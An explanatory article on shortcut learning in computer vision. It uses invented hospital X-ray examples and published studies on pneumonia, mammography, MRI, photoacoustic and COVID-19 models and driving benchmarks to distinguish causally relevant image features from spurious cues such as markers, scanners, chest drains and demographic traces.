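# Causal and Statistical Features in Safety-Critical Computer Vision

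## How a vision model comes to rely on the wrong cue

Computer vision systems judge what an image shows, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether the shape ahead of a car is a person. To build either kind of system, engineers collect many images, label each with the right answer, and adjust the weights of a neural network (the millions of numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies which part of the image the network should use. It may learn to use the shadow that pneumonia leaves in the lung, but it may also learn to use the letter that a technician put in the corner of the film, if that letter happens to correlate with the disease.

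The letter is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the disease, object or hazard being detected. The shadow is a *causally relevant feature*, one that a mechanism ties to the target and that should stay tied to it wherever the model is used. A pedestrian detector can go wrong the same way as the X-ray model. If nearly every person in its training footage stands at a zebra crossing, the stripes predict a person about as well as the person's appearance does, and the detector may miss someone away from a crossing.

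### What training optimises

A *classifier* is a model that sorts images into categories. For a chest X-ray, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of pneumonia. A *loss function* converts each score into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty and a confident correct answer receives almost none. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average penalty.

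That average doesn't show how the model arrived at its score. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a network that learns to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can lower its loss by relying on either the bird's own features or the water in the background. Some shortcuts reflect real correlations, since waterbirds do spend their time near water. Others come from how people collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A larger and more random sample would remove the signature's correlation with waterbirds, but not the water's.

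### An invented example: two hospitals

The numbers in this example are invented. Hospital A admits frail inpatients and supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia. Hospital B sees mostly outpatients and supplies another 1,000, including 50 from patients with pneumonia. Each hospital's technicians place their own marker in the corner of the film.

A network that reads only the marker does best by predicting the rate at each film's hospital, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for B, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.44. A network that ignores the image and predicts the overall rate of 0.225 for every film averages 0.53. Reading the marker therefore reduces the loss by about 18% without using any information from the lungs, and training adjusts the weights toward this reduction as it would toward any other.

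If the alarm threshold lies between the two scores, the model calls every film from A pneumonia and every film from B clear. *Sensitivity* is the share of films with the disease that a model flags, here 400 of 450, or 89%. *Specificity* is the share of films without the disease that it does not flag, here 950 of 1,550, or 61%. Both depend on the threshold, but the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting half; 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In the pooled data, the diseased film comes from A and the other from B in 54.5% of such pairs, and the model ranks these correctly. In another 41.2%, both films come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.545 plus half of 0.412, or 0.75.

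| Films | With pneumonia | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (1,000) | 400 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Hospital B (1,000) | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Both together (2,000) | 450 | 89% | 61% | 0.75 |

Within either hospital, where a doctor would use it, the model cannot distinguish one patient from another, although the bottom row alone makes it look like a middling diagnostic model. The effect can be larger in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) got an AUC of 0.861 on real X-rays from two American hospital systems by ranking patients on hospital alone.

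A network that uses only the marker is an extreme case. More often, one would expect a network to use both the marker and the shadow, because using the marker still lowers the loss after the network has learned to detect the shadow. Suppose a certain shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, at both hospitals. Before anyone looks at the lung, the odds of pneumonia are 400 to 600 at A and 50 to 950 at B. The shadow triples these odds, so a patient who has it has a 67% chance of pneumonia at A and a 14% chance at B.

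Relying on the marker is statistically sound as long as each hospital's mix of patients stays the same, and a good doctor also considers how common a disease is on the ward. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by counting as shortcut bias only the reliance that exceeds what a statistically optimal classifier would show on the same data. The marker is still a problem because the mix of patients at each hospital can change without notice, and the images do not record it.

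### Confounding and intervention

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where the correlation comes from. Frailty makes pneumonia more likely, so one chain of arrows runs from frailty to pneumonia, then to the shadow in the lung, and then to the film. Frailty also sends patients to hospital A, so a second chain runs from frailty to hospital, then to the marker, and then to the film. No arrow connects the marker and pneumonia. They correlate because frailty contributes to both, and such a common cause is called a *confounder*. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw essentially the same graph, in which a confounder affects the diagnosis and the nuisance variable, and the image depends on those two variables. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself.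 The 2024 survey recommends keeping the word for the common cause, since the cue already has a name.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts the arrows that lead into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for it is do(X = x), in contrast to merely observing that X has the value x. Among films that carry A's marker, the rate of pneumonia is

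P(pneumonia | marker = A) = 400/1,000 = 0.40.

Now imagine that a technician tapes A's marker over the corner of all 2,000 films. The same 450 patients still have pneumonia, so

P(pneumonia | do(marker = A)) = 450/2,000 = 0.225,

and B's marker would give the same figure. The difference between 0.40 and 0.225 is entirely the work of the confounder. The model's output, on the other hand, does respond to the tape: it now flags all 2,000 films.

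*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a causal variant of shortcut learning, in which the model learns P(Y | X) when the target is P(Y | do(X)). Observational data alone cannot distinguish the two. The formula suits tasks that predict an effect from its cause, but in diagnosis the image is the effect. Adding a shadow to an X-ray does not give the patient pneumonia, so a sign of disease must count as relevant for some reason other than causing the disease.

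### When the cue and the disease part ways

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. Suppose the region moves its inpatient wards from hospital A to hospital B, so that A now supplies 50 cases of pneumonia per 1,000 films and B supplies 400. The markers and the lungs of patients with pneumonia look the same as before. The marker-reading model now has a sensitivity of 50/450, or 11%, a specificity of 600/1,550, or 39%, and a pooled AUC of 0.25, which is worse than chance.

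Not every shift harms a model that relies on the marker. If both hospitals bought scanners that produce brighter images but kept the same markers and patients, a model that used only the marker would score as before, while one that used the lung might do worse. The marker model's accuracy drops when the link between marker and disease weakens or reverses, or when images come from a third hospital whose marker was not in the training data.

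### Why a random test split cannot reveal the fault

Developers normally hold back a random part of their images, train the model on the rest, and report its performance on the held-back images. If they hold back 400 of the 2,000 invented films this way, on average 200 come from A, 80 of them with pneumonia, and 200 from B, 10 with pneumonia. Sensitivity is again 89% (80/90), specificity 61%, and AUC 0.75. The held-back films have the same correlation as the training films because the same process produced both. A bigger test set would give the same misleading numbers with narrower error bars.

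The random split catches *overfitting*, in which a network memorises its training images and fails on others, but it misses shortcuts, which also work on new images from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the original task, so no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network was using.

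Scoring each hospital separately would expose the model that relies on the marker, but only if someone has recorded which hospital each image came from and thought to check. Cropping out the visible marker may not help either. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) put three collections of mammograms through identical preprocessing, which included removing labels and markers, and a classifier still identified the source of an image almost perfectly. Such traces make a shortcut available, but a diagnostic model may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a network can contain information about the hospital without the diagnosis depending on it.

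### Why the easier cue often wins

Hermann and colleagues found that a network does not always rely on the most predictive cue, so it may use the marker even when the lung predicts pneumonia better. They separate a cue's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a hint about the class. When the researchers enlarged the circle to make it more available, a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied on the circle even when the square's colour was the better guide. In their simpler synthetic data, linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. On this account, a network could rely on a tint or texture that covers the whole film rather than on a small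 lesion.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a strong version of the result for a two-layer network. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which the network can determine only by combining them. The third entry is a shortcut because it equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so their loss shrinks and little remains to push the weights toward the true rule. Even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent, the trained network is almost always right on examples that fit the shortcut and almost always wrong on the exceptions.

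The proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the lists grow longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. The two invented hospitals are much closer to this milder case, since the marker points to the wrong diagnosis in 650 of their 2,000 films (clear lungs at A, pneumonia at B).

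More data only partly solves the problem. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network replaces a simple shortcut with a more complex feature once the improvement in predicting the labels outweighs the added complexity, which can happen as the dataset grows. They also identify conditions in which a smaller dataset is safer because it keeps the network from learning complicated, unreliable cues. Another 100,000 films from A and B might well teach a network to read lungs, but the marker would remain exactly as predictive as before.

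### History

Geirhos and colleagues grouped these failures under the name *shortcut learning* in 2020. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s by a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans appeared to read and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse numbers on cards. Hans got 98% of the answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% when nobody present knew it. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could stop the horse at any number by making the movement on purpose.

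*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised pictures of horses with excellent test accuracy. A heat map, which marks the pixels that seem to have influenced an output, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the decision of a deep neural network trained on the same pictures, but that network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the picture. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the heat maps by hand, and an automated search later found it.

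## What counts as a causally relevant feature in an image

A source tag has nothing to do with horses, but other cues are harder to classify. A plastic tube shows up on a chest X-ray because a doctor has already found a collapsed lung. A patient's age shows in the bones, and age does affect the risk of disease. Whether a model may use such cues depends on what "relevant" means, and machine-learning papers seldom settle that. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on spurious correlations, the field's usual name for shortcuts. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal definition. Far more objected to a cue because it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is one a person would not use (18%), and some papers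 gave several of these reasons.

These standards can conflict. The moon's phase drives both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, so changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but Bell and Wang point out that it is stable and that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. A definition that required a direct causal link would exclude this cue, but one that required only a lasting mechanism would include it. That mechanism could run from the target to the feature, from the feature to the target, or from a third variable to both.

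### Causal and anticausal tasks

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a prediction task *causal* if it predicts an effect from its cause and *anticausal* if it predicts a cause from its effect. Their example of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits. Someone intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movements that produce the image. A network that identifies the digit from the image is therefore predicting the cause from its effect.

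The direction matters because of an assumption that runs through the paper: the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so either can change while the other stays the same. In an anticausal task the mechanism is P(image | label). A classifier estimates the reverse quantity, which also depends on how common each label is:

P(label | image) = P(image | label) × P(label) / P(image).

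This is why the same lung shadow meant a 67% chance of pneumonia at the invented hospital A but only 14% at B.

The direction of causation between an image and its label depends on where the label came from as well as on what the image shows. To determine the direction, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If photographs of skin lesions are labelled with biopsy diagnoses, editing a photograph would not change its label, because the laboratory examines tissue. The cancer causes the lesion's appearance, and the task is anticausal. If a dermatologist instead labelled the same photographs "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at them, an edit could have changed the labels, so the task is causal.

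Outlines of brain tumours are also causal, because radiologists draw them while looking at the scan. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on such outlines learns to draw them as those radiologists do, and these outlines may not match the tumour's true edge.

Labels taken from radiology reports do not all depend on the image alone. A report's writer may also have relied on blood tests or other results, so editing the image would have changed some conclusions but not others. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, has labels of this kind, and that an earlier audit of such data found positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the image no longer shows the disease, a network can match the label only by using something else, such as a trace of the treatment.

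### Signs of disease are effects

Because a sign of disease is an effect, "causal feature" cannot mean "cause of the label" in diagnosis. For an anticausal label, the informative intervention is on the disease. Suppose someone could cure the pneumonia and take the same film again. The shadow would clear, while the hospital's marker would stay in the corner. In the do-notation, the shadow passes this test because

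P(shadow | do(pneumonia)) > P(shadow | do(no pneumonia)),

and for the marker the two sides are equal.

For a causal label, a feature is relevant if changing it in the image would have changed what the annotator wrote or drew. This can be the wrong standard for the task. If a quirk of the scanner's contrast led radiologists to draw every tumour slightly too large, that quirk is a cause of the label, but a surgeon who wants to know where the tumour ends would prefer a model that ignores it.

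A set of labelled X-ray films does not reveal which features are causally relevant. In *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis*, Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz (2022) doubt that images alone contain enough information to identify causal links, and expect them to help only in combination with medical knowledge. We know from following patients, for example, that curing pneumonia clears the shadow on the film.

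### Active, dormant and distractor road users

A network that learns to drive from recordings predicts how the driver responded to the scene, so its task runs from cause to effect. Here the editing test must apply to the scene rather than the video, because removing a pedestrian from the street at the time might have changed the driver's path, but editing the video afterwards could not have.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, build their definitions on that idea. Their benchmark examines vision-language-action models, which take camera images, write out reasoning in words and output a driving path. It sorts everything visible in a scene by its effect on the car, whose state S consists of its speed, acceleration and change of heading. An object X is *active* if

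S(scene) ≠ S(scene with do(X = absent)),

where X is missing throughout the preceding two seconds. It is *dormant* if it is not active now but could become so within half a second through a single physically possible move. Anything else in view is a *distractor*.

In one example, a car approaches an intersection with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a vehicle parked on the right shoulder. The light is active because it causes the car to proceed. The pedestrian is dormant because a step into the road would change what the car must do. The parked vehicle is a distractor. An object's type doesn't determine its status, though. A parked truck is active if the car is steering around it. The route matters too, since a vehicle to the left may be dormant while the car goes straight and active when the car has to change lanes.

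The definitions leave out some objects that matter for safety. To keep the dormant class from including every visible car and pedestrian, Chembu and colleagues count only moves that a road user would make by its own agency, and only if the road user shows some intent to enter the car's path. A parked car's door that might open does not count, nor does a pedestrian who stands near the crosswalk facing away. A careful driver leaves room for both, so a "distractor" is not necessarily safe to ignore.

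"Active" also describes what influenced the recorded car, which may differ from what should have influenced it. If the driver never noticed a cyclist, removing the cyclist changes nothing, and on a strict reading the cyclist is not active. The removal test also has trouble with redundant causes. A car waiting at a red light while someone crosses in front of it would stay stopped if only the light or only the person were removed, so neither passes the test. The benchmark's questions about necessary causes address this by requiring a check for other simultaneous causes.

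Applying the definitions takes judgment. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, drafted a causal graph for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid graphs. Nine in ten of their edits changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor.

### Relevance and reliance

*Relevance* is whether a feature matters in the world, and *reliance* is whether changing the feature changes a given model's output. A model can rely on an irrelevant feature or fail to rely on a relevant one.

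| | Changing it changes the output | Changing it leaves the output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant (lung shadow) | Sound use of evidence | Missed evidence |
| Not relevant (corner marker) | Shortcut in use | Harmless |

The model that used only the marker had both faults, since it relied on the marker and missed the shadow. A model can also have only one of these faults. For example, a pedestrian detector that has not learned to use zebra crossings as a cue may still fail to detect people in dark clothes.

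Any test of what a model's decision rests on needs a measure of how much the model relies on a feature and a separate standard for whether that feature is relevant. If someone brightens an X-ray and the pneumonia score drops, the model relies on brightness, but whether that is a fault depends on what brightness indicates about the lung. A radiologist can declare a marker in the image irrelevant without knowing anything about the model. The standard also has to come from outside the training data, because the marker predicts the training labels well and would otherwise count as relevant.

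A model can encode information about a feature without relying on it, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict the patient's self-reported race. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The experiment didn't test whether the original network used this information to detect disease, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that such models are likely to build racial cues into their decisions.

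In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) tested whether the age information in a network affects its errors. They trained networks to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, then froze them and used them to estimate patients' ages. The estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained on age directly. They then trained 125 versions, using a second training objective to increase or decrease the amount of age information, and checked whether the difference in error rates between younger and older patients changed with it.

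On the original data, these differences correlated weakly with the amount of age information in the model, with a rank correlation of 0.22 in magnitude. When the researchers skewed the data so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the rest, the correlation rose to 0.67, and when they balanced the ages, it was no longer significant. Among models that contained about equal amounts of age information, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data. A separate model for skin conditions contained plenty of age information and was worse at finding acne in older patients, but changing the amount of age information had no systematic effect on that gap. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects whether a model uses a shortcut but does not measure how strong the shortcut is.

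### Traces of treatment and equipment

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air gets into the space around the lung, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes the drain as a variable of the healthcare process with no causal link to the diagnosis. This is not quite right on a causal graph, where the collapse leads to a diagnosis and the diagnosis leads to a drain. The drain is therefore an effect of the disease and would pass the same test as the lung shadow.

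The drain doesn't count as a relevant feature because it is inserted only after someone has made the diagnosis the model is supposed to supply. Patients with a drain have already had treatment and are at much less risk. Those who most need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet, and the 2019 paper found far worse performance on these untreated cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributes much of a gap in performance between men and women to the same cue. The definition of relevance therefore has to include the model's purpose. The mechanism must have produced the feature by the time the decision is due. The drain would be fair evidence for a researcher counting past cases in an archive.

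The type of scanner is a less clear case. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reports, from the work of Zech and colleagues, that images from portable scanners are more likely to show disease because staff usually take these machines to sicker patients. Part of this link may be an effect of the disease, since pneumonia can leave someone too weak to go to the X-ray room. This effect occurs before diagnosis, so the objection to the drain does not apply. General frailty probably explains another part of the link, since it makes both pneumonia and a bedside X-ray more likely.

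The link between scanner type and disease depends on how the hospital uses its machines. If it bought more portable scanners and used them on everyone, scanner type would no longer help predict disease, even though the patients had not changed. Staying within one hospital does not prevent the problem, according to *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), an earlier version of the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, because intensive-care and outpatient scanners may serve patients with very different rates of disease. A mechanism that depends on local practice is a weak reason to call a feature causally relevant, and most hospitals would do better to treat the scanner as a shortcut.

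### Age and race

Unlike the drain and the scanner, some features that networks use have not been identified. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the published version of *Reading Race*, reports that networks could predict self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be nearly impossible. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on data from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The researchers looked for an explanation but did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the mix of diseases 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, networks could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole.

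Nobody has isolated the feature here, so it is hard to judge its relevance by whether it is tied to the disease. We can only judge the attribute, such as age or race. Brown and colleagues treat these two differently. Ageing changes the body and raises the risk of many diseases, but they regard race as a social construct, so a model's use of it in diagnosis is likely to be a shortcut. Their results for an enlarged heart, another chest X-ray finding, fit this view. Unfairness between Black and White patients was correlated with the amount of racial information in the model, and some versions were fairer than the original with no loss of accuracy.

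The distinction between causal and statistical features is imperfect. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that some diseases, including heart disease, are more common in Black patients, so race can predict illness in a given population. But they define race as a social, political and legal construct, and a correlation that depends on living conditions and access to care can differ between populations. A model's use of race is also hard to supervise, because a radiologist looking at the same film could not tell if the model used race to misclassify patients.

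### Patterns that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this weakness to patterns that predict the label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. In one experiment, they altered images toward another class and relabelled them as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", so only the invisible pattern matched the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical response, stresses that networks trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the brittle patterns from the training images, the networks resisted attack better but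 lost accuracy.

So some patterns that look like noise carry real information about the label. That doesn't make them causally relevant, since the hospital's marker carried information too. Not all adversarial examples depend on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a more useful distinction for this section, between predictive patterns bound up with shapes and textures that people recognise and dataset artefacts with no such connection.

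A faint texture that scarring leaves in lung tissue would count as a causal feature, because curing the disease would change it. A trace of one hospital's image compression would be merely statistical, because a cure would not affect it. The question in the philosophical response is whether people would use these patterns if they could see them, and they surely would use the scar texture. Bell and Wang make the related point that requiring a model to use only what a person would use conflicts with the aim of building models that outperform doctors. A feature that people cannot see may therefore still be relevant, but radiologists cannot judge its relevance as they would a shadow's, because to them it looks like static.

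### Whether context is legitimate evidence

Doctors routinely use context, and there is a good case for letting models use it too. By Bayes' rule, a model that ignores how common a disease is among similar patients discards evidence. For example, breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Brown and colleagues warn that removing such information may reduce clinical performance. Their effusion experiment partly supports this, since models with less age information were slightly fairer but less accurate overall on the original data.

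Against this, Brown and colleagues expect reliance on such attributes to add mistakes for atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer or dark-skinned people with melanoma. A model may also give the attribute too much weight and direct signs of disease too little, which amounts to stereotyping, or rely on a correlation in a hospital where it doesn't hold. When Brown and colleagues skewed the data by age, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, because age now helped to predict the label, but the disparity between age groups grew sharply. With balanced ages, the AUC was 0.883 and the disparity almost disappeared. For this finding at least, the models could do without the correlation with no measurable loss in AUC.

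Another problem with a model using context from the image is that the doctor who reads the score usually knows that context already. In the example of the two invented hospitals, suppose the shadow is as common among the sick at one hospital as at the other, and likewise among the healthy. A model that uses only the shadow gives a patient who has it a 47% chance of pneumonia, based on the pooled rate of 22.5%. A doctor at A, where the rate is 40%, adjusts this to the correct figure of 67%. A model that also uses the marker already outputs 67%. If the doctor makes the same adjustment to that score, the result is 82%, which is too high because the adjustment counts the hospital's rate a second time.

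This is a reason to keep context separate and state it openly, not to ignore it. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend much the same for anticausal tasks on statistical grounds. They suggest first modeling how the label produces the image, then using Bayes' rule to account for how frequent each label is. For the hospital or the scanner, a developer can at least try to do this by removing the cue from the image and entering it as a number. Age is harder to separate because it changes the same bones and organs that a doctor checks for disease.

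## Shortcuts found in medical imaging models

A developer can remove a cue from an image only after someone notices that models use it. Since 2018, researchers have found medical imaging models using cues from four sources: the equipment that took the image (acquisition), the choice of patients for the dataset (selection), treatment the patient had already received, and marks people added to the image (annotation). The source of a cue affects where a model will fail. Scanner traces differ between hospitals, so testing a model at a new hospital has a fair chance of revealing that it relies on them. A model that relies on chest drains, which are a sign of treatment, may pass the same test because they look much the same everywhere.

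### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Acquisition and selection effects often occur together, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained one model on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, then measured each model's AUC on X-rays held back from training.

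| Trained on | NIH films | Mount Sinai films | Both pooled | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The same network that scored 0.931 on the pooled test scored only 0.733 on NIH films alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone. Pooling inflated its internal score because, as with the two invented hospitals, recognising the hospital is enough to rank most pairs in the pooled test correctly. In Indiana, this network did best of the three. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, but they give no sign that pooling the hospitals made the network worse at reading lungs.

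In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test films and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled films and 0.641 in Indiana. The gain on pooled films therefore came from the difference in rates. The lower score in Indiana suggests that the network also learned less about lungs, although the confidence intervals overlap.

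A network trained to identify the hospital a film came from was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. It made heavy use of a metal token that technicians place in the corner, but could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

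X-rays also differed between departments within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

### Traces of the scanner

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the pneumonia study could not isolate the effect of the machine itself. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect with breast MRI scans from one university hospital, where some scanners had a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and others 3 tesla. The task was to decide whether a slice of the scan contained a tumour. For training and validation, the researchers took slices with tumours only from one type of scanner and tumour-free slices only from the other. They then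 tested the networks on 150 randomly chosen patients, without planting any link between field strength and tumours.

Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy in validation but 52% and 55% in the test. They had learned to classify 1.5-tesla slices as tumours and 3-tesla slices as clear. Networks trained on ordinary random samples scored between 77% and 82% on the same test patients. Ten repetitions with different patients showed the same pattern.

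Planting a correlation did not always have this effect. When tumour slices came only from Caucasian patients and tumour-free slices only from Asian patients, test accuracy was still 71% to 72%, and part of the drop may come from a smaller training set. Planting a correlation with the type of surgery had little effect. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that a cue must be easy to extract as well as predictive for a network to rely on it. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 attributes and built their dataset around the two that misled networks most, field strength and whether the image was upside down. A hospital would rarely have such a perfect split by accident, so the experiment shows that networks will use these cues when they are present, but not how often they occur in practice.

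Even imaging machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four machines of one commercial model and found differences in laser energy, electrical noise and broken sensors. For two of the machines, they also had images of people with and without peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs.

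The researchers first corrected the images for known defects, for example by replacing the signal from broken sensors. A network still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. A 3 by 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the image, gave an AUC of 0.98 when the network had all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 when it had only one.

Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the disease, with three-quarters of the healthy people coming from one machine and three-quarters of the patients from the other. According to their supplement, these networks had an AUC of 0.82 on test data with the same imbalance, 0.68 on balanced data and 0.52 when the imbalance was reversed. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.76 or 0.77 on all three test sets. The networks trained on imbalanced data therefore did worse even on balanced test data, where the machine predicted nothing, because they had learned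 less about the disease. When all the patients in the training data came from one machine and all the healthy people from the other, the AUC was 1.00 on test data with the same split and 0.00 on test data with the split reversed.

Each of these networks had only 96 training samples and might have learned more about the arteries from a larger dataset. But small datasets are normal for a new imaging method, and the obvious way to enlarge them is to pool data from several centres. The machines also differed in hardware generation and in the membrane that covers the probe, even though they shared a name.

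### Which patients end up in the dataset

How images are selected for a dataset determines which of the traces already in them will predict the label. In an extreme example from the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in 2020 often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any consistent difference between the two collections separated the classes perfectly.

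In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 films gathered online, many of them figures from scientific articles, and 112,120 negative films from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected networks trained on the Spanish films to do better elsewhere, since the positive and negative cases came from one region, but those networks failed in much the same way on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives had all come from a single hospital, and the positives from several hospitals at a different time.

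Performance can drop at a new hospital for other reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. Simpler networks, which some researchers expected to pick up fewer misleading cues, did no better. Performance also didn't improve when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. That change should have helped if the networks were merely failing on infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

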